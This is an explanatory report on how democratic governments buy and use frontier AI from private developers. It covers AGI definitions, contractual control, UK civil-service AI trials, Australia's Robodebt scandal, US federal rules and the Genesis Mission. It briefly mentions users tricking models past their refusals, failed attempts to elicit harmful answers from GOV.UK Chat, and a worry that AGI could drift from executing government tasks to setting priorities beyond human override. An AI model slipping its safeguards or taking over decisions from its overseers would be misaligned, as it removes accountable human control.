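# How democratic states are likely to use AGI and superintelligence built by private companies

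## What it means for a democratic state to use AI it did not build

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so a democratic government that wants to use one has to reach an agreement with its owner. Much of the law that now applies to AI developed from government purchases of ships, software and consultancy. AI strains that law in two ways. A sufficiently capable system could do much of the work of officials, including work that requires judgment. The company that made the system also usually keeps running it after the sale, which gives the company a say in what the government may do.

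### AGI, superintelligence and where the technology stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive work. The second term is ambiguous in American official language because, since 29 September 2026, the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, not only ASI.

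Others define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, interprets this as requiring both breadth and autonomy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for ten equally weighted abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57% overall and zero for storing long-term memories. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the score is out of date.

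Where a definition draws the line can have legal consequences. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that nobody can apply a regulatory trigger or contractual right that depends on AGI until somebody defines the term, and that whoever defines it gains power. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar shows the difficulty. Sanders called for a ban on "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), which roughly describes ASI. But their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call that AGI, and it might cover products already on sale.

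When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions, when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard conditions, which erase that reasoning after every move, it scored 62.7%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, does not regard the result as proof of AGI, because the game worlds are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

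In November a rival company, Anthropic, released Claude Fable 5.2. One of its engineers gave the model an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. Over eight days Fable coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents and produced one that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The AI commentator Ethan Mollick, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls Fable "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Whether or not it counts as AGI, anyone, including a ministry, can now buy systems that carry out long pieces of professional work with little supervision.

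A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains one and sells access to it. Governments rarely train such models themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which industry produced 87, universities produced one, and industry and universities together produced five. OpenAI alone produced 19. Fifty of the models came from the United States and thirty from China, so for most democracies the supplier is likely to be foreign as well as private. Buyers also have less public information than they used to, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how much data they were trained on.

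### The bodies that make up a state

Several bodies share a democratic state's powers over a technology, and they can want different things and act separately. An elected executive sets policy and directs the agencies, which sign the contracts and run the systems. A legislature controls the money, writes the statutes and can demand reports. Courts decide whether any of the others exceeded their authority, though usually only after someone with a grievance brings a case.

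The US Congress used the defence law for fiscal year 2026 to make the military plan for AGI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the defence department to set up a committee of its most senior officials and officers by 1 April 2026. The committee must draft policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", a term the statute leaves undefined, and must consider how humans could override them. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part. According to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a neighbouring section requires a department-wide framework for testing AI before and after purchase. Congress can thus require the military to plan and report, but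 it does not operate the systems, and it gets much of its information from the department it is supposed to check.

These bodies also fight each other. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order threatening to withhold $42 billion in broadband funding from American states whose AI rules his administration found too restrictive, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 148*. A developer facing a demand from one part of the government may therefore have the support of another.

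### Customer, regulator, partner, owner

A state can stand in four relations to a developer, and each comes with its own legal instrument and its own room for refusal.

As a customer, an agency buys access under a procurement contract. The state can ask for a lot because it is a large buyer. *AI Roundup 148* reports that the White House budget office issued guidance requiring language models bought by federal agencies to follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Congress added physical and cyber security requirements for AI procurement in the defence law, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among its notable provisions. The developer can still decline to bid, reject particular terms, or sell only with limits on what the customer may do with the model. The agency can then look for another developer to buy from. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over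 limits on use began as this kind of disagreement but went beyond it.

A regulator can bind developers through statutes, agency rules, licences and fines, whether or not they sell to the government. Sanders and Casar's bill, which Congress has not passed, is an extreme example. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place, and punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty". A developer cannot lawfully ignore a valid rule, but it can challenge the rule in court, lobby to change it, or keep its product out of the country.

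In a partnership, a government and a developer cooperate voluntarily, under a memorandum of understanding, a research agreement or a public commitment by the developer, and each contributes something the other lacks. For instance, Anthropic let outside evaluators, including the British government's AI Security Institute, test Fable 5.2 before release. Such agreements seldom carry penalties, so a developer can narrow or end them. A government may get information this way that it has no legal power to demand, but it may lose that access when the company's management or attitude changes.

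A state that owns or commands an AI developer does not need its consent. A legislature can nationalise a company by statute, with compensation where the constitution requires it, and a government can buy a controlling stake. In the United States, the president can also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies accept government orders and fill them first. It is a harder legal question whether this power extends to demanding a different product, such as a model with its safeguards removed. The company can go to court, and its engineers can resign. Resignations matter more than they would in a steel mill because a frontier model quickly loses its lead without the people who know how to improve it. Proposals for a state takeover of the leading AI project have to account for the risk that these people leave.

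In their early 2024 essay *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal favour a milder form of public ownership. They think it is self-evidently undemocratic for a few people at a few companies to decide whether to build AGI. If the public does want it, they argue, private research needs a publicly funded counterpart, a "public option", although they admit this would take far more money and ambition than existing American programmes. A state with such an option could turn down a private supplier.

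Most governments hold several of these positions at once, often through different bodies. A defence ministry may be negotiating a contract while the legislature debates fines for the same company. This gives the state leverage that no ordinary customer has, and the developer has reason to worry that the state will punish it over a commercial disagreement.

### What the buyer gets

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which needs powerful computers to run. Most buyers of frontier models never receive the file. They send requests over a network to computers that the developer or a cloud company operates, and receive answers back. This arrangement, access through an application programming interface (API), was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 models in Stanford HAI's count. Customers pay according to use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and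 Sol* lists the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, as $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model returns. The customer holds a licence to use the service on the developer's terms for as long as the contract runs.

Those terms include a usage policy, the developer's written list of forbidden uses. Like any other contract clause, it depends on somebody noticing a breach and acting on it. Safeguards work faster because the developer trains the model to decline certain requests and may add filters that block others, so a forbidden task fails when someone attempts it. Anthropic uses such safeguards to sell one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse, and organisations must apply to build cybersecurity or biomedical applications with Mythos 5.2. OpenAI likewise limited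 access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

The developer can also change a model's safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that it had "adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests" in the GPT-6.2 generation, after tests showed that users could more easily trick the models into misbehaving. An agency whose work lies close to such a boundary could find that the model refuses a task it performed last month. The customer also doesn't choose when, or whether, new versions arrive. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

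A state has less control over a hosted AI model than an army has over the trucks it buys. The army owns the trucks, and the manufacturer cannot see where they go, stop them from taking a particular road, or take them back because it objects to the war. It can withhold spare parts, but the effects are slow. The seller of a hosted model can limit in advance what the model may be used for, change it overnight, and end the service by closing the customer's account. Depending on the contract, the seller may also be able to see how the customer uses the model.

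The contrast is one of degree. Modern military aircraft also depend heavily on their makers' software and maintenance, and some AI arrangements leave a government less dependent on the developer. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a government that has downloaded such an "open-weight" model can run it indefinitely and retrain it. A government can also negotiate to run a closed model on computers it controls. The developer then can't switch the model off, but the trained-in refusals remain and improvements still come from the company.

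Governments and developers disagree about whether sellers should keep this much control. Governments have a strong argument that the law should set the limits on public power, because voters can remove ministers but not a chief executive. Developers answer that they know best where their models fail, and that some abilities are too dangerous to hand over without conditions. OpenAI, for example, judges that Astra may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Civil-liberties advocates are in an awkward position. A company's restriction may protect people where the law has not caught up, but those people usually cannot enforce it, and the company can drop it in exchange for a bigger contract.

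### The narrow corridor

The contractual questions raise an older question about how strong a state should be. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the power of the state and the power of society roughly balance. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign, they call a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan", and one that society cannot check a "despotic Leviathan". The state and society keep competing for power, and new technology can shift the balance without anyone intending it.

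In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea to AGI, which they define as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. They think AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side.

AI can make a state despotic by making monitoring cheap. Many laws are tolerable because nobody enforces them fully. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. American regulators could see every instance, and the software was recalled in 2022. If a state held people to that standard, with AI watching every camera feed, it could punish them for ordinary behavior. AGI can also produce an absent Leviathan if companies, citizens and criminals adopt it faster than public agencies do.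 They can then hide money and identities in ways too complex for officials to follow, and the state loses both control and legitimacy.

These pressures reach government through three channels, the first of which is the discretion of individual officials. Narrow AI suits simple, repetitive decisions and leaves the hard ones to people. AGI could make both kinds, and Bullock and colleagues expect that most tasks would then go by default to "artificial bureaucrats". They think this could make government fairer. The US tax authority audits claimants of a tax credit for low earners at a high rate, partly because those returns are simple enough for its rule-based software. A more capable system could audit the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI system the way they can punish an official, and a single model used by many agencies could repeat the same mistake in all of them.

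AGI would also change the structure of agencies. Scholars of administration distinguish street-level bureaucracies, where officials deal with people and use their judgment, from system-level ones, where software makes the decisions and few such officials remain. AGI could extend the system-level form to almost everything, perhaps as one system running many copies of itself. Bullock and colleagues think the centralisation of control that might follow would be incompatible with free institutions, even if the system does exactly what its controllers want.

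The remaining channel is democratic feedback, the ways citizens tell a government what to do. Researchers have experimented with language models that predict a person's policy preferences, and such a "digital twin" might one day vote or comment on that person's behalf. Governments could learn far more about citizens' opinions from digital twins than from elections. But the twins could also be inaccurate or open to manipulation, and citizens who delegate their participation may give up something of value even if the twin always predicts their preferences correctly.

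The paper by Bullock and colleagues is conceptual, and its evidence comes from much weaker AI systems. They reviewed an American inventory of more than 1,000 federal uses of AI and found mostly data processing and decision support, and no agents doing varied, complex work alone. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides, also depends on more than intelligence. In a field study they cite, a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear process for doing so.

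There is also disagreement about the remedy. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock recommends that a human official formally approve high-stakes outcomes. Lazar and Pascal doubt that this would hold up. They think automating a task and then relying on people to step in at critical moments is doomed, and they expect AGI to gradually move from carrying out the tasks of government to choosing them, and then to setting the priorities. The dispute is over whether officials would keep using their power to say no once the machine was nearly always right.

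Private ownership of AGI does not quite fit Acemoglu and Robinson's picture of a corridor between state and society. A government that rents its AGI could gain much more power over its citizens while losing power to its supplier. A developer that restrains the government is not "society" in their sense, since the public has little control over the developer either.

### Five questions for any case

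Which way a particular arrangement pushes depends on details that general theory cannot supply, and five questions bring most of them out.

1. Who supplied the system? A domestic company, a foreign one and a government's own engineers leave a state with very different alternatives.
2. Who set the limits on its use? They may come from a statute, a contract, a usage policy or the training of the model, and the people who can change them differ accordingly.
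3. What law applied, and did it bind the agency, the developer or both?
4. Who could refuse? Candidates include the company, its engineers, the official at the desk, a legislature that holds the money, a judge, and the person on the receiving end.
5. What happened when public authority and private control came into conflict? Contracts and policies describe what each side may do, and a clash reveals what each side can do.

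## Everyday administration: British AI trials and Australia's Robodebt

Government software can help an official decide a claim, or it can make the decision, with a person stepping in only if somebody complains. If an official notices a bad summary, it only wastes their time, but a bad automated decision can leave a citizen with a wrongful bill. Britain's recent AI trials have mostly tested software that helps officials. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made decisions about citizens. It used simple automation rather than modern AI, comparing two databases and then doing a division.

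### Copilot in the British civil service

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 British government employees in 12 organisations had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 days over a working year. The figure is based on users' own estimates rather than timed work, from a survey that 7,115 of them answered near the end of the trial. Each chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts took the midpoint of each band and counted the top one as 60 minutes.

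Survey respondents were probably keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Microsoft's usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, yet only 2% of respondents said they never used it. If the non-users missing from the survey saved no time, the true average saving was lower than the survey average. Still, 82% of respondents didn't want to go back to working without Copilot.

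The Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 licences and also ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. The 300 usable diaries covered 1,424 tasks. Unlike the larger trial, the evaluators counted time as lost if someone threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was there. This correction reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours.

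The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
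| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one unusually quick or careless participant could account for any of these gaps. But the Excel result is a reason to be cautious about the diaries. The people who kept them believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but those observed using it were slower and made more mistakes.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both rely mainly on users' own estimates, and in both, users thought they had saved time. The department did not find robust evidence that the saved time raised productivity, but it says it collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it. Some users spent the saved time on strategy and others on a lunchtime walk. Users also made little use of the tool, averaging just over one Copilot action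 per working day.

A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a comparison group. The department surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, adjusted for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But it gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, had no measurements from before the trial, and it too relied on self-reports. The studies together make a small saving likely, and 26 minutes is more likely too high than too low. They tested products from late 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the systems on sale now. Even with those earlier products, the gain depended on the job. Government engineers in a separate 2025 trial saved 56 minutes a day, according to Markson's *Cross-government AI trial finds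 daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

### Humphrey and the company agreements

Microsoft supplied Copilot as a finished product. For other jobs, the British government writes its own software and pays only for access to the underlying model. Its Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside government, built a suite of these tools called Humphrey.

One of them, Consult, sorts the responses to public consultations into themes. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Bathgate's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. The government hopes to save up to £20 million in staff costs with it, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. The incubator's *Insights* page summarises its evaluations. In a consultation on disability benefits with more than 85,000 responses, human reviewers left Consult's suggested themes unchanged 73% of the time and spent 19 seconds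 on each response. They could have been that fast because the suggestions were good or because they had stopped reading closely, and the rate of agreement is consistent with either. A Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures provides better evidence, because experts also reviewed each of its more than 2,000 responses by hand. Using Consult barely changed the overall ranking of themes.

Extract, which runs on Google's Gemini, turns old planning documents into digital records. The incubator tested it with over 30 local authorities and estimated that it halves the time this takes, but concluded that a person must check and correct every record. Since June 2026, every local planning authority in England has been able to use Extract.

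The suite's chatbot, Redbox, summarised long documents and helped staff find specific facts across large numbers of them, according to DSIT's *Redbox*, the official record of the tool. More than 6,000 civil servants used it before the incubator closed it and retired the code in December 2025. The trade department carried on with its own version. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department got Redbox running in a month in 2024 and then rebuilt it around particular jobs, such as checking a submission before it goes to a minister. A department that holds the code can keep a tool running after its makers stop working on it, but still has to get the model from somebody else.

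The government also signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, then announced a partnership with Google Cloud and a memorandum with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum covers investment, the use of AI in public services and the sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. Bathgate points out that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

Such an agreement proved weak in April 2026, when OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project that had grown out of the memorandum, and ministers had no contract to enforce. OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation, particularly of copyright. A few weeks earlier the government had backed away from letting AI developers train freely on copyrighted works. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, told Computer Weekly, in *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*, that the pause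 might be a way to press for clearer government support, though he also thought OpenAI had commercial reasons for caution.

### From answering questions to acting

GOV.UK Chat, another tool built inside government, uses official guidance to answer the public's questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. It does not decide cases. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions in two pilots. Its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. The standard is strict, and many of the answers marked inaccurate were incomplete rather than false, but an incomplete answer can still lead someone to miss a condition for a benefit. Users also made 508 attempts to trick it into giving harmful or inappropriate answers, and all failed.

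The latest version runs on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud. The team chose them for accuracy and speed after also testing open models. It designed the system so that it can switch models later, which gives it some protection if a supplier raises prices or changes its terms. The government decides what the tool may talk about, but Anthropic decides how the underlying model behaves.

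Ministers made Chat available in the GOV.UK app in 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* cites research suggesting that it could answer up to half of callers' questions. As the next step, the government and Anthropic are building an agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It will guide people through official processes, beginning with finding work. It will be optional, and in January 2026 the government expected to pilot it later that year, according to the department's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. The government has yet to publish results.

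In 2026, a British pilot called Project Dromos used AI tools to find more than 1,300 security flaws across 18 departments, as CNA reports in *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. The government fixed all the critical ones and is spending another £24 million to expand the work. The day before the government confirmed the findings, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there were signs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. Departments have less choice about how quickly to adopt AI for security than for drafting, because attackers have the same tools.

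### How Robodebt worked

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, pays people by the fortnight, and claimants report what they earned in each one. The tax office holds annual totals supplied by employers. For years Centrelink had compared the two and had staff investigate the mismatches, sometimes by asking an employer for payslips. That was slow, and staff handled about 20,000 cases a year. In 2015 the government began a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, that took most of the investigating out:

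1. A computer compared the income a person had reported with the tax office's annual figure.
2. If they differed, the agency wrote to the person and asked for an explanation, often about jobs held years before.
3. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't prove what they had earned in each fortnight, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment on record.
4. It recalculated every benefit payment as if the average were the person's actual income, and treated the difference as a debt. For a time it usually added a 10% penalty.
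5. The agency recovered the money from later benefits and tax refunds, or sent private debt collectors.

At its peak the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week.

Robodebt's error was to average a person's annual income across all 26 fortnights of the year. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and claim benefits in the other 13, when they earn nothing. They correctly report A$2,000 for each fortnight in work and zero for each fortnight on benefits. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person falsely appears to have A$13,000 of undeclared income from the fortnights when they were claiming.

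Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rates were more complicated.) Someone who earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would be entitled to only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing. Averaging also understates their income in the fortnights when they worked, but they claimed no benefit then, so this doesn't reduce the false debt.

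Averaging is harmless if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people on benefits do casual or seasonal work or move in and out of jobs, so the method was least reliable for the people it was most likely to be used on.

### Why it took so long to stop

The scheme was also unlawful. Australian law ties a person's benefit to their income in each fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of what they earned in a given fortnight. Lawyers in the social services department had warned of this in late 2014, before the scheme began, but the government went ahead without changing the law.

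In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, began ruling that debts based on averages had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An appeal could have led to a public ruling, but the agency did not appeal, and it kept calculating other people's debts the same way. Frontline staff had also warned their managers, and newspapers had been printing stories about people with false debts since the end of 2016.

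A court case forced the government to stop raising debts solely from income averages in November 2019, some five years after its lawyers' first warning. About a week later, the government conceded the claim, brought by Deanna Amato, a local government worker. The Federal Court declared by consent that the demand against her was invalid because the agency had no proper basis for concluding that she owed the money.

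In May 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after evidence emerged about how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

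Much of that evidence came from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel testimony, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. In her report of July 2023, Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had kept the legal problem out of the papers that went to Cabinet, and that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It also concluded that the scheme, which was designed to save billions, had cost more than it saved. In February 2025 the national anti-corruption body, which had at first declined to act, decided to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it.

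The Australian government ran Robodebt without an AI developer, chose the rule and had advice that the rule was unlawful, so public control of the technology did not protect anybody. Tribunal members and staff could object but could not stop the scheme, and people had to disprove their debts with payslips that many no longer had.

### American rules for civilian agencies

The United States has rules that might catch a system like this before it starts. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It singles out "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as access to benefits. Agencies must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it, train the staff who run it, and give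 people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers can waive requirements and may exempt small pilots.

M-25-22 covers purchasing. Contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and agencies must avoid depending on one seller, for instance by making sure they can move their data elsewhere. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which sets out the two "unbiased AI" principles and requires agencies to obtain documents such as a model's usage policy. These rules give civilian agencies more say over what they buy, but they don't cover national-security systems. They are also instructions from one part of the executive to another, unlike the European Union's binding duties on public bodies, and a citizen would struggle to enforce them in court.

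The checks in M-25-21 might not have caught Robodebt either, because M-25-21 does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, as Robodebt did. An agency could therefore face more checks for using a language model to help with benefit claims than for sending out thousands of debt demands based on a faulty formula.

American agencies must also list their uses of AI every year. The government-wide inventory for 2024 contained more than 2,100. At the Department of Health and Human Services, the number rose by a further 65% in 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*. That made the department's list more than eight times as long as in 2022. Over half of the entries were pilots or not yet deployed, so the list is a better measure of interest than of use. The department's civil-rights office cited "staffing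 shortages" as its reason for trying ChatGPT on investigations, in a year when the department fired thousands of employees. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that AI could make government better but could not replace all human decision-making.

### Are slow institutions the obstacle?

British officials mostly blame institutions, not models, for slow progress. The government ran a year-long set of pilots called the AI Exemplars, and some grew large. Probation officers, for example, have used AI to summarise more than 150,000 meetings. But the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that moving beyond the pilot was slow and expensive for most projects. Procurement rules and data that weren't ready held teams up, and departments kept duplicating each other's work. The government now plans fewer,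 larger projects.

Staff don't seem to be the main obstacle. The FDA, a British union for senior civil servants, surveyed 2,067 of them for a report with the Fabian Society, a think tank. In *Back civil servants to 'rewire Whitehall', report urges*, the union says 72% had used AI to improve their team's work or wanted to, but only 29% had been consulted about it. A union has an interest in being consulted, and people who answer a survey about AI may be unusually keen on it, but the result fits the official account.

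The trade department's trial of Redbox ended in March 2025, but the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), did not come out until 28 September 2026. By then the incubator had retired the original Redbox, and the government had replaced the department. A developer can release several generations of models in 18 months.

Weak models also held back adoption, at least until recently. Copilot's slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, and legal and policy staff found the tool of little use for work that needs exact wording. The Government Digital Service credits better models for part of the rise in GOV.UK Chat's accuracy, and it opened the tool to more people only after that rise. A cautious department had good reasons to wait in 2024. Those reasons are weaker now that models can do days of professional work, but procurement and poor data are still obstacles. So is the problem in Bullock and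 colleagues' tax example, where a correct answer reached an office with no process for using it. The claim about slow institutions therefore holds for the spread of tools that already work, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of why early tools stayed in the pilot stage.

Moving faster also has dangers. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that a government that falls too far behind may rush to adopt AI during a crisis, and that careless adoption could leave it with unsafe systems or open to manipulation. Robodebt went from an official proposal to a pilot within months in 2015, and the department might have considered its own legal advice if it had moved more slowly.

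### Would a better model have prevented Robodebt?

The government already knew about the flaw in the averaging, which a modern language model would spot immediately if asked. Its lawyers had explained the legal problem before the scheme began, and tribunal members and claimants explained it again afterwards. The computer did the division correctly, but managers chose to treat the result as proof of a debt and made claimants disprove it. They continued after being told that this was unlawful, and they would have given a more accurate model the same instructions.

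Capable AI could also help governments avoid bad shortcuts like Robodebt's. The government averaged people's annual income across fortnights because proper investigation was expensive, and AI could make it cheap. A system that collected payslips and bank records, calculated each fortnight's income separately and passed doubtful cases to a person might have found the real overpayments without raising false debts. The government would still have needed a law requiring evidence for each debt, and someone with the power to halt the scheme when that evidence was missing.

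A better model could also make this kind of failure harder to see. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that when software selects the evidence and drafts the decision, the official who signs keeps the formal authority but loses the practical means of checking. Niu compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital administrations have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This may be because failures there are harder to see, or just because there are fewer of them. Robodebt came to light partly because it was so crude. People could compare the agency's figure with an old payslip and see that it was wrong, and their lawyers could point to one faulty calculation behind hundreds of thousands of debts. If each person had received a separate and plausible explanation of what they owed, it would have been much harder to show that the same mistake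 had affected them all.

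## The Genesis Mission: commercial AI in publicly funded science

An AI system's mistakes are usually easier to catch in a laboratory than in a benefits office. If a model predicts that a new alloy will survive extreme heat, researchers can make the alloy and heat it. A wrong prediction wastes their time, but it doesn't put a member of the public in debt, as a benefits error can. The Genesis Mission is an American programme that applies AI to laboratory research, using the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, decades of government-funded scientific data, and private companies' models.

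President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the effort with the Manhattan Project. The order sets no numerical target, but the Department of Energy (2025) announced the same day that the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, applies this target to the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on research and development each year. Scientific output has no agreed unit, so it may be hard to tell in 2035 whether the mission has succeeded.

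### The platform, the challenges and the deadlines

The order requires the department to build a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform. A researcher logs in once, picks a model through a "Model Access Gateway", and can then connect it to the laboratories' datasets and simulation tools and run large jobs on government supercomputers or in a secure cloud. The order also envisages AI agents that test hypotheses and direct experiments in robotic laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* describes these as closed loops that would cut the time to a solution from years to months.

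Most of the order's deadlines fell within nine months. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify available computing, 120 to choose its first data and models, and 240 to review the laboratories' robotic facilities. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, it had to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. The order doesn't require the department to publish most of this work, so outsiders can check only the most visible steps.

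*DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department published 26 challenges on 12 February. That fits the order's timetable, which allowed 60 days for a first list and another 30 for the White House to review and expand it. The department demonstrated the platform on 22 July, a month early. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes the demonstration as a pre-recorded video, shown after several delays, that left some of the audience slightly disappointed. A video is weak evidence that the platform already worked for a particular challenge.

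*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), finds that the 26 challenges mostly grew out of projects already under way at the laboratories. A few have targets that outsiders could check, such as building nuclear reactors in half the time and cutting their operating costs by more than half. Others range from predicting water supplies to digitising old nuclear records. IFP thinks 26 is too many, and points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. By November the list had grown to 33, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*.

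### What companies and the government contribute

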